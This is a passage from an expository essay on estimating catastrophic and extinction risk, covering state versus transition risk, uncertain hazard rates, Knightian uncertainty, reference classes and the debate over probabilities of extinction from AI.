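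Whether people should ever stop drawing is the subject of a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones. In Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, one person is born in each period, inherits enough knowledge to consume an amount c, and decides whether to do research. Research kills them with a small probability π. Otherwise it raises their consumption by a fraction g, and the next person inherits the improvement. If they do no research, they consume c in safety. With the welfare of being dead set at zero, research is worthwhile if

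(1 − π)u(c(1 + g)) > u(c),

which for small gains is roughly

g > [π/(1 − π)] × [u(c)/(u′(c)c)].

The last fraction is the value of being alive for the period, as a multiple of what the person consumes. If that multiple keeps rising as people get richer, so does the right side, and any fixed gain eventually stops being worth the gamble.

Whether society ever stops doing risky research again depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When η is below 1, the value of life rises only in proportion to consumption, so research that is worth the risk for poor people is also worth it for rich ones. When η is 1 or more, society eventually stops the research. For example, suppose η is 2 and welfare is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so that life is just worth living when c is 1. If each round of research raises consumption by 2% but carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death,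 people stop once c reaches about 20.6. Starting from a c of 2, that takes 118 rounds, and the chance of surviving them all is about 89%.

The deaths in this model could be scattered through the population, like those from asbestos, or could represent one disaster that ends the whole economy, as Jones (2010) notes in an earlier draft of *Life and Growth* with a slightly different model. If they represent one disaster, a society with η below 1 grows until the disaster comes, which it eventually does with probability one. A society with η of 1 or more stops taking the risk and, if it has survived until then, lasts forever.

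Stopping research looks so good in the roulette model partly because research there never makes anyone safer. Jones therefore adds life-saving inventions in a richer model, where concern for safety might slow consumption growth from 4% to 1% a year, for instance, but never stops it. The roulette model also assumes that a society is perfectly safe once it stops inventing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk model, by contrast, stopping forever makes catastrophe certain.

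### How fast to go through a transition

Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring the two approaches together by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress, Ȧ, as well as on the level of technology, A. Leaving out spending on safety for the moment, the hazard rate is

λ = λ₀A^α Ȧ^ζ.

If the exponent ζ is zero, the speed of development has no direct effect, and all the risk is state risk. If ζ is above zero, the danger comes from developing new technology and disappears when development stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples are a laboratory doing frontier work on viruses and a project building an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

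Faster progress now does two things. It multiplies the danger in each year by a power of the speed, and it reduces the number of years spent on each step. Adding up the danger step by step gives

∫ λ dt = ∫ λ₀A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

The effect of faster technological development on risk depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. Suppose a stretch of development carries a cumulative risk of 0.1 at normal speed. The table shows the cumulative risk if humanity goes through it twice as fast.

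| Exponent ζ | Cumulative risk at double speed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 93.2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.141 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 81.9% |

Jones's roulette and the simplest version of the urn have an exponent of 1. Each experiment carries its own risk, regardless of how many others are going on, so doing ten in one year is as dangerous as doing one a year for ten years. If the exponent is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when done at the same time than when done one after another. That could happen if people usually learn from one accident how to avoid the next, but don't have time to when the experiments happen all at once.

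If all the risk is transition risk, stopping is the safest course, because humanity never attempts the remaining steps. A society that only slows down still attempts all of them, and if ζ is below 1, slowing down raises the total risk.

When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk in more cases. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption, the value of ζ below which a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk rises from 1 to 1 + β/(η − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to the share of possible output that people consume. In their worked example, β is 2 and η is 1.5, so the threshold is 5. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety, and this spending protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new diseases has this effect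 because one system can catch a leak from any laboratory, but protective equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect.

The real world presumably contains both state risk and transition risk. In a passage from their December 2025 revision, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the case in which the transition hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then raises transition risk while lowering state risk, so a finite growth rate can minimize total risk. That rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

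Suppose that a stretch of technological development at normal speed carries 0.08 of cumulative state risk and 0.02 of transition risk. If ζ is 2, the total at m times normal speed is 0.08/m + 0.02m. This is 0.1 at normal speed, 0.08 at double speed, and 0.1 again at four times normal speed. At half speed it is 0.17, and it grows without limit as m approaches zero. Double speed is safest in this example, but other values could give a different safest speed, and nobody has measured the real ones.

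The analysis so far assumes that only the planner's spending can change the danger of each step. But people might use extra time to learn how to take the step more safely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for a company developing AI. The company faces a state risk for every month it operates a model and a step risk for every gain in capability. Neither slowing down nor pausing would help by itself, because slowing down adds months of state risk without reducing the step risk, and a pause suspends the step risk but not the state risk. In Gan's scenario, however, the company can do safety research first and then follow its original path of development, with no milestone more than a year late. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a set ceiling. These figures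 rest on one forecasting group's judgements, and the result would be much worse if safety research were less productive than that.

### Bombs, boats and sails

EA Forum suggests that most existential risk is transition risk, because natural dangers tend to be state risks, while human-made ones tend to be transition risks and are much larger. Nuclear weapons complicate this argument. Their invention was a transition, and the fear of burning the atmosphere disappeared after the first test, but a nuclear war could start in any year that the weapons exist.

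That state risk isn't steady either. Jones recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought the odds of nuclear war were at least one in three and perhaps as high as 50%. A nuclear war might not have ended humanity, but those few weeks may have carried more danger than many of the quieter years put together. Averaging the risk over the years obscures these spikes, and calling it a "transition" leaves out the decades of exposure between them.

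The risk that remains after a transition can matter more than the risk of the transition itself. If a transition carries a 20% risk and complete safety follows, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving ten centuries. If a state risk of 0.1% a year remains afterwards, the chance is only about 29%.

In an online exchange about Thorstad's argument, one participant compared state risk to the chance of falling off the side of a boat at a random moment, and transition risk to the chance of falling in while putting up the sail. The sail has to go up only once, so not knowing when someone will try is no reason to think the danger will stay high forever.

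The participant gave an example in which raising the sail carries a 50% risk and everything else is safe. Nobody knows when the crew will try, so the example estimates the chance using a rule of thumb from Pierre-Simon Laplace. After one century without an attempt, the chance of one in the next century is 1/3. If none comes, the chance for the century after that is 1/4, then 1/5, and so on. The risk of catastrophe in the next century is therefore half of 1/3, or about 17%. If that rate were constant, the crew would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting 100. In the example, the chances are instead 58% and 51%, and they never fall below 50%. But the crew can't be sure that the danger will have passed by any particular century.

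Another participant objected that the sail metaphor adds nothing to the argument. They said that society has always been moving from one condition to another, and that nuclear weapons became a permanent danger that rises and falls with international politics. They saw no reason to expect the next invention to be different. The first participant agreed that nuclear risk is better understood as a state risk, but thought that most of the risk from AI comes from a transition. They also agreed that the metaphor gives no reason to expect safety afterwards, and that a gradual decline in state risk would have the same effect on the value of the future. A third participant thought that nuclear risk also looks like a transition over a long enough period, because the area that the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk.

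The objector also asked why the risk would have to become tiny rather than settle at around 1% per century. At that level, the later future is worth 99v, so removing a one-off 20% risk now gains 20v. This is 20 times the gain under a constant risk, but only a hundredth of the gain when 10,000 safe centuries follow.

The first participant accepted that a very long future requires a very low risk, but thought that some chance of reaching such a future is enough for making decisions. Suppose someone has a 10% credence that this century's 20% risk is a one-off followed by 10,000 safe centuries, and a 90% credence that it will recur forever. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 201v. Nearly all of that value comes from the 10% credence, which we can't check against any record of past civilizations reaching safety.

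## The case for an uncertain rate that is revised each year

Someone can believe that the world faces the same risk every year without knowing how large that risk is. Supporters of an uncertain rate think people should reason about catastrophe as the used-car owner does about breakdowns, assigning credences to several possible rates and revising those credences each year.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be safe, with no risk, or fragile, with a 2% risk every year. The forecast for the first year is therefore 1%. A quiet year is slight evidence that the world is safe, because it was certain in a safe world and only 98% likely in a fragile one. After one quiet year, the probability the forecaster assigns to a fragile world drops from 50% to 0.98/1.98, or 49.5%. It falls to about 33% after 35 quiet years and about 12% after 100, when the forecast for the next year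 is 0.23%.

Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the world isn't fragile, so it lowers the forecaster's estimate of the risk in later years. If the forecaster already knew whether the world was fragile, the outcome of one year would tell them nothing about the next.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

Experts have put the chance of a nuclear war in the next year at around 1%, and some writers have compounded that figure to reach a chance of more than 50% over a century. An objection raised in an online essay is that this treats an expert's credence like the known bias of a coin. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads after a million heads in a row. A forecaster who gives nuclear war a 1% chance this year isn't certain of the underlying rate, and might well give a lower figure after 50 years without a nuclear war.

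The essay's author simulated both ways of reasoning. In an example with a deliberately high starting risk of 5% a year, compounding that rate gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century, while revising it after each year without war gives a 17% chance. With inputs the author considered more realistic, the chance of war within the century was 76% with compounding (about 1.4% a year) and 57% with yearly revision.

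A reader of the essay wondered whether many published long-range estimates are extended from short-range ones, which would make them too high. The author replied that it depends on the evidence behind them. If a forecaster has the equivalent of much more than a century of data, compounding a short-range estimate over a century is nearly right.

### Years in any order

The essay uses an exchangeable model, an idea that goes back to *La prévision* (1937) by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A forecaster's beliefs are exchangeable if the order of outcomes doesn't affect the probability assigned to them. Such a forecaster would think a century with nuclear wars in 2040 and 2070 exactly as likely as one with wars in 2050 and 2060, and would revise the forecast for 2101 in the same way after either. A forecaster who treats the years as independent, with a known rate, would not revise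 it at all.

De Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no events can be represented as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments, as Poirier (2010) describes them in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*. The forecaster reasons as if each outcome were a toss of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics*, each set of credences about the bias corresponds to exactly one exchangeable rule for predicting the next outcome, and vice versa.

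Using an uncertain rate helps explain what a yearly chance of extinction could be, given that humanity can go extinct only once. De Finetti thought statisticians could do without true chances because predictions were enough. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey kept physical chances and treated only the credences about them as subjective. A forecaster can use the same arithmetic on either view. But the series of yearly outcomes ends if humanity goes extinct, so each year's forecast has to be a hazard rate, meaning the probability of extinction that year given survival until then.

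### Three beliefs that agree about the first year

Three hypothetical forecasters all give a 1% chance of catastrophe in the first year. One is certain that the rate is 1% a year, which implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

Another spreads credence over every rate from 0 to 100%, using a curve called a Beta(1, 99) distribution. Its height at a rate p is 99(1 − p)^98, so low rates get most of the credence. The average rate is 1%, and half the credence is on rates below 0.7%. To find the chance of surviving n years, take the chance at each rate, which is (1 − p)^n, weight it by the credence in that rate, and add up the results:

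∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n × 99(1 − p)^98 dp = 99/(99 + n).

For a century this is 99/199, so the chance of catastrophe is about 50%. This distribution is one of several reasonable starting points when no catastrophe has ever happened.

A forecaster who thinks the world is equally likely to be safe or to face a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe puts the chance of surviving n years at ½ + ½ × 0.98^n. Over a century, the chance of survival is 56.6% and the chance of catastrophe is 43.4%.

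| Belief about the yearly rate | Catastrophe in year 1 | Catastrophe within 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Forecast for year 101 after a quiet century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | 1% | 63% | 1 in 23,000 | 1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Even chance of 0 or 2% | 1% | 43% | 50% | 0.23% |

The three forecasters agreed about year 1 and then saw the same quiet century, but their forecasts for year 101 differ by a factor of more than four.

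For any given first-year chance, uncertainty about a constant rate lowers the long-run chance of catastrophe. The reason is easiest to see over two years. If the average rate is m, the chance of surviving both years is

average of (1 − p)² = (1 − m)² + variance of p.

If a forecaster is certain of the rate, its variance is zero. Any uncertainty raises the chance of survival for the same average rate. An even chance of 0 or 2% has a variance of 0.0001, which raises the chance of surviving two years from 98.01% to 98.02%. After a century, the difference is 20 percentage points. The result holds for more than two years because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, so its average is at least as high as its value at the average rate.

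The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. A Beta(10, 990) distribution also averages 1% but is much more tightly concentrated around that figure. It gives a 62% chance of catastrophe over the century, almost the same as a known rate of 1% would give.

The uncertainty also has to be about a rate that persists from year to year. If a new rate were drawn at random each year, with an even chance of 0 or 2%, a year without a catastrophe would be no evidence about the next one, and the chance of a catastrophe over a century would be 63% again.

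### Why the rate seems to fall

The forecaster with the Beta(1, 99) distribution gives catastrophe a 1 in 100 chance in the first year. If that year is quiet, the forecast for the next is 1 in 101, then 1 in 102, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is therefore

99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × …,

and nearly everything cancels to leave 99/(99 + n). Somebody who was certain that the world's actual risk would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101 to 1 in 102 would give the same chance of catastrophe for every date.

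All mixtures of constant rates look like a single falling rate. Worlds with high rates tend to suffer the catastrophe early, so the longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is to be in a world with a low one. If a forecaster gives credence p_j to each possible rate λ_j, the overall hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = Σ p_j λ_j e^(−λ_j t) / Σ p_j e^(−λ_j t).

The forecaster's expected hazard rate starts at the average of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest one. At any moment, it falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, calculated using the credences the forecaster would have after surviving that long.

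*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman 1998) uses the same equations in an argument about interest rates. This argument is separate from Weitzman's later and better-known "dismal theorem" about catastrophic losses. Economists often discount benefits centuries away using an average of the interest rates they think possible. Weitzman argued that they should instead work out what a future dollar is worth today at each possible rate and then average those values.

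Suppose the interest rate for the next 200 years is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. At the average rate of 3%, with continuous compounding, a dollar received at the end of that period is worth about a quarter of a cent today. But it is worth 13.5 cents if the rate is 1% and almost nothing if the rate is 5%, so its average value is 6.8 cents. This is 27 times as much, and equivalent to discounting at a steady rate of 1.35%. Over longer periods the effective rate approaches 1%, because the 5% scenario contributes practically nothing to the average.

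The economist Christian Gollier found that a similar argument led to the opposite conclusion. It carries today's cost forward to the date of the future benefit, instead of bringing the benefit back to today. Averaging what the money would have earned by then gives an effective rate of 4.65% in the same example, and the rate rises towards 5% over longer periods. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by taking into account how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each scenario. If people plan their spending optimally and the uncertainty about the rate is permanent, the two methods agree, and the rate falls towards the lowest possible value.

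The argument is simpler for extinction. The chance of surviving to a given date is the average of the chances at each possible rate, weighted by credence, so Gollier's puzzle doesn't arise. This matters for the dispute between Stern, who used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and Ng, who argued for less than 0.01%. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should give humanity about a 31% chance of lasting 5,000 years. Compounding the average of the two rates would give only 6%. If humanity did last that long, that person should then put the yearly risk at about 0.011%, close to Ng's figure.

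A falling rate also fits how people treat delayed rewards. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, assumes that a promised reward might never arrive. If the risk of losing it had a known, constant rate, risk-neutral people would discount the reward exponentially. In experiments, people's short-term choices depart from that pattern in a way consistent with a hazard rate that falls as the delay gets longer.

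### Only one run

No one can tell from a single history whether the risk is falling or whether it was always low and people are only learning that. Researchers have met the same problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks. They plot an agent's success rate on tasks against the time each task takes a person. Toby Ord and others concluded from the shape of such curves that an agent's chance of failing in each minute falls as a task goes on.

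*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, and so can tasks on which the failure rate rises. Running each task more than once provides the missing information. Suppose an agent completes half the tasks of a certain length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, it will succeed in both of two runs 25% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

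Zhao applied a version of this test to public data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. In one of the two datasets, five of the strongest models showed evidence of a rising rate. That result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that repeated runs are independent. It might also mean only that longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human working time doesn't capture.

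Humanity has one run. Nobody can restart the twentieth century a hundred times and count how often it ends in catastrophe.

The difference still matters for deciding what to do. Suppose somebody could remove all of the first year's risk, and we count only the next 10,000 years. If the rate is certain to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 101 and so on, this adds about 4.6 years to humanity's expected survival. If the rate is constant but unknown, with a Beta(1, 99) distribution, it adds just under one year. Without the intervention, the two cases give identical survival forecasts, but when the rate is unknown, the worlds with the most risk to remove are also the ones that stay dangerous afterwards. This extends Thorstad's result that, for a known constant rate, making one period safe is worth one period of life whatever the rate is.

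Participants in online debates have correctly argued, citing Weitzman, that even a modest credence in lasting safety gives humanity a long expected future. Over the next 10,000 years, humanity can expect about 457 years of survival if the annual risk follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution, compared with 99 years if it is known to be 1%. But uncertainty about a constant rate doesn't make removing this year's risk more valuable. Removing it becomes more valuable only if we give some credence to worlds that are dangerous now and will become safe later. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as space settlement or a benign superintelligence that neutralizes the other threats.

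### Changing rates and linked catastrophes

A mixture of constant rates can't represent a growing danger, because its forecast can only fall or stay level as long as humanity survives. A forecaster who had started in 1644 with the Beta(1, 99) distribution for nuclear war would, after 300 quiet years, have put the chance for 1945 at 1 in 400 and been more confident than ever that the danger was small. But those years gave no evidence about a world with nuclear weapons, because nobody could have fought a nuclear war during them.

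In the discussion of the essay on nuclear forecasts, its author accepted this limit and wouldn't use an exchangeable model over long periods because the underlying risk isn't stable. Another participant cited Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century as an example. Most of that risk comes from AI, which the participant considered a transition risk, so extending the figure to later centuries would be a mistake even with an uncertain rate.

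The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general problem. A forecaster who spreads all their credence over a set of hypotheses seems certain that one of them is true. If every hypothesis in the set has a constant rate, no evidence can persuade the forecaster that the rate is rising. Forecasters can give some credence to changing rates from the start, or rebuild the model when a new weapon or technology appears. Either way, they have to judge how the world is changing, and the more it has changed since a year without a catastrophe, the less that year should reassure them.

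The models so far also include only one kind of catastrophe. Different kinds can have common causes. For example, a breakdown in international cooperation could make nuclear war more likely and also make a pandemic harder to stop. A long peace is then some evidence about pandemics too, which forecasters would miss if they revised their estimate of each threat separately. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most economic models treat different hazards as independent, though it gives all human-made dangers a single constant yearly rate itself.

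Links between catastrophes can lower the total risk. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century. The chance that at least one happens is 19% if they are independent, but only 10% if they can only happen together.

But links between disasters can also make them deadlier. The same 2025 paper cites scenario exercises in which a natural disaster and a human-made one together end humanity, though neither would alone. A war could leave people much less able to survive a pandemic by destroying hospitals, scattering medical staff and stopping vaccine production. Suppose a great war and a severe pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening this century, and humanity could survive either one but not both. If the two are independent, the chance of extinction is 1%. If a war would raise the chance of a severe pandemic to 50%, the chance of extinction is 5%, even if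 the overall chance of a severe pandemic is still 10%.

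## The case against precise probabilities, and how to decide without them

The forecaster with the Beta(1, 99) distribution gives catastrophe a 50% chance over a century. A forecaster who starts with a Beta(1, 999) distribution gives it 9%. When a danger is new, there is little evidence for choosing between the two distributions. Some economists and philosophers conclude that nobody can justify a precise probability for an unprecedented danger, and they look for ways to decide without one.

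### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" for a danger that people can manage because they have enough similar cases to measure its frequency. He borrowed the example of a champagne maker, some of whose bottles burst every year. Nobody can tell which bottles will burst, but the share hardly varies, so the maker can treat the breakages as a fixed cost. Insurers manage the risk of fire in the same way, by pooling thousands of buildings.

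A manufacturer wondering whether to enlarge a factory can't do the same, because there is no large group of similar decisions to count. The manufacturer still makes an estimate, and may also have a view on how reliable it is. But Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such a judgement as a measured frequency, and called these cases true uncertainty.

Knight accepted that the difference was one of degree. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always find similar cases if they define "similar" loosely enough. They can also judge an estimate by the past record of the person who made it, though mainly within a particular field.

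In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. The uncertainty is "bounded" if people can narrow a probability to a range, such as a 1% to 5% chance of disaster, but have no idea where in that range it lies. It is "pure" if they can't set any useful bounds. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but that a likely example is whether at least 100 million people will survive for another 10,000 years. Most people could say only that the chance is above 0% and below 100%.

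### Which cases are similar?

Suppose a 60-year-old woman who smokes and swims every day wants to know her chance of living to 80. The figures for women, smokers and swimmers all differ, and she belongs to all three groups. This is the reference class problem. Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one can classify the same event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification.

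Philosophers often think the reference class problem arises only if probability is defined as a frequency. Hájek argues that the main rival interpretations, including versions of the view that probabilities are credences, have their own forms of it. People can hold any credence that fits with their other credences, but if they want past cases to guide it, they have to choose which cases.

The estimated probability of human extinction depends heavily on the reference class. Treating humanity as a typical vertebrate species, which lasts about 3 million years, gives a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 30,000 per century. But humanity is also the only known species with nuclear weapons, and that class has a record of only about 80 years. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't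 solve it for an individual case.

### Three ways to estimate extinction from AI

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no known method can justify a probability of human extinction from AI. They object to using such forecasts in public policy, but accept that the forecasts may help companies and have no objection in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do has to explain why, and can't do so with a number that the forecaster can't explain.

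An inductive estimate is based on past cases. Car insurers might get estimates that differ by 20% depending on which past drivers they use, which is accurate enough for their purposes. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

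A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes gives a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect that night. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, where the chance of a catastrophe can be estimated even though nobody has observed one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. They also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. This method works because asteroid impacts are purely physical, while the danger from AI also depends on future inventions and on how people govern them.

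The last kind of estimate is subjective, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a guess. They point out that forecasts of extinction from AI differ by factors of a hundred or more, even among people who spent months trying to persuade each other.

### A hundred million forecasts

People might still trust a guess from somebody who has often been right. Knight thought that most business depends on judging other people in this way. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that even a good record on rare events would be nearly impossible to recognize.

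They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, so G's figure for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better average score?

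A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. F and G differ only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%. Even there, G loses little, because giving 1% to something that doesn't happen is almost as good as giving it 0%. Over all questions, F's advantage averages about 0.000025 points per forecast, while luck moves each score by several tenths of a point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling F and G apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take on the order of a trillion.

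The number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and the same reasoning gives on the order of a hundred thousand forecasts. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, one or two thousand forecasts would probably be enough. A forecasting platform could conceivably collect that many, but only about events whose outcomes people can check, and someone who forecasts those well may not be good at forecasting extinction.

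Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates of rare events upward. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, while overestimates barely worsen the score. Forecasters who aren't sure of the true figure do best by reporting the mean of the figures they consider possible, which can be much higher than the one they think most likely. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a risk is 0.01% and 10% confident that it is 5%. The mean is 0.51%, about 50 times the more likely figure. That mean is the person's credence that the event will happen, so reporting it isn't a bias, and it is the right figure for an expected-value decision.

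### Criticism from within the field

Cremer and Kemp (2021), who work in existential risk research, criticize the field's methods in *Democratising Risk*. They doubt that Ord's methods justify the scientific credibility ordinary readers will give his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. They add that journalists have repeatedly reported this estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers other permanent losses.

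These numbers become more dangerous when people multiply them by enormous values. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1% chance of 10^54 future people. On that assumption, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and any error in it greatly changes the result.

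Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers divide up the danger. Most books on existential risk list hazards, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI, and discuss whether each could kill everyone. Researchers on climate and disasters also consider who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and what harm the response might do. Cremer and Kemp give the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might be fairly safe on its own, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would return very quickly. Assessing spraying and war separately would leave out the risk from the two combined.

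They think the usual approach favours speculative dangers, because researchers can tell a complete story about how AI might kill everyone but find it harder to do so for climate change. They suggest a plausibility threshold to keep the field from spending money and attention on fictional events. A threshold would exclude some far-fetched stories, but setting one requires at least a rough judgement of probability. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, the risk researcher Seth Baum pointed out that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible. The researchers he was answering agreed, but thought the field could easily improve both rigour and accessibility.

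### Trying to do without numbers

Some people respond to the lack of precedent by saying that the chance of a total nuclear war in the next century must be 50/50. Rob Wiblin, of the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests asking them for three probabilities: the chance of such a war in the next 100 years, the chance in the 100 years after that, and the chance of at least one over the full 200 years. By their reasoning, they have to answer 50/50 each time.

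Wiblin calls this a contradiction. Strictly, all three answers can be right, but only if a war in either century guarantees one in the other, which nobody believes. They can't all be right for extinction, because humanity can't go extinct in both centuries, so a 50% chance for each makes extinction within 200 years certain rather than 50% likely. Sunstein similarly objects to the old principle that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat all outcomes as equally likely. He argues that if they have no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another, they also have no reason to think the outcomes are equally likely.

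Narayanan and Kapoor don't say 50/50, so Wiblin's test doesn't refute them. But a government that gives no number still has to act or wait, and its choice implies a range for the probability. Suppose it turns down a $1 billion programme that would halve the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If money is all that matters, it is acting as if the chance of the disaster is below 0.2%. If it then pays $10 billion to halve the risk of another $1 trillion disaster, it is acting as if the chance of that one is at least 2%.

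Economists such as Milton Friedman have used this idea to deny that Knight's distinction matters. Sunstein replies that choices reveal what people believe but not whether they have good reason to believe it. One could work out subjective probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face uncertainty. The implied figures are nevertheless a useful check. Officials who would be embarrassed to defend a figure below 0.2% in public should reconsider turning the programme down.

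*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numbers make forecasters accountable because others can check who was right. It recommends using numbers alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can interpret the same number very differently. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that a 15% chance of doom made her a techno-optimist.

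### Intervals instead of single numbers

One compromise is to give a range. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) recommends this for missing data in general. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a survey respond, and 60% of them say yes. The usual method assumes that everyone else would have answered similarly, which gives 60%. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if all the others would have said no, to about 73%, if all would have said yes. Surveying ten times as many people won't narrow this range if a third of them still don't respond.

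Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers reach a precise answer through assumptions that nobody has good reason to believe. Dominitz and Manski criticize Bayesians who spread credence over the possible assumptions for the same reason, because they often have little basis for choosing one spread over another. The same objection applies to the forecasters who used Beta distributions. One answer is to keep several distributions and revise each separately. With Beta(1, 99) and Beta(1, 999), the forecast for the first year is between 0.1% and 1%. After a century without a catastrophe, the range for the next year is about 0.09% to 0.5%.

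Intervals can also pass Wiblin's test. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century but could be anywhere between 1% and 20%, the risk over two centuries is between about 2% and 36%. Each figure in the second range comes from a figure in the first, so the two ranges can't contradict each other.

But whoever gives a range still has to justify its ends. Dominitz and Manski refer to a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", the principle that stronger assumptions produce stronger but less believable conclusions. Nobody could dispute a range of 0% to 100% for the probability of extinction, but it would be useless to a government deciding what to spend. A narrower range is more useful, but it raises the same questions about evidence as a single number.

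### How much a measure has to achieve

Cost-benefit analysis has been central to US regulation since 1981. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) says the method has a blind spot for harms whose probability analysts can't quantify with reasonable confidence. Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem by calculating how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost.

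To answer that, analysts need to put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, explains that economists usually infer this value from what people will pay for safety. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million, which isn't the price of any particular person's life.

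Suppose a safety measure costs $900 a person. With a life valued at $10 million, it pays for itself if it cuts each person's chance of death by at least

900 / 10,000,000 = 0.00009,

or 0.009 percentage points. That is about 1 in 11,000.

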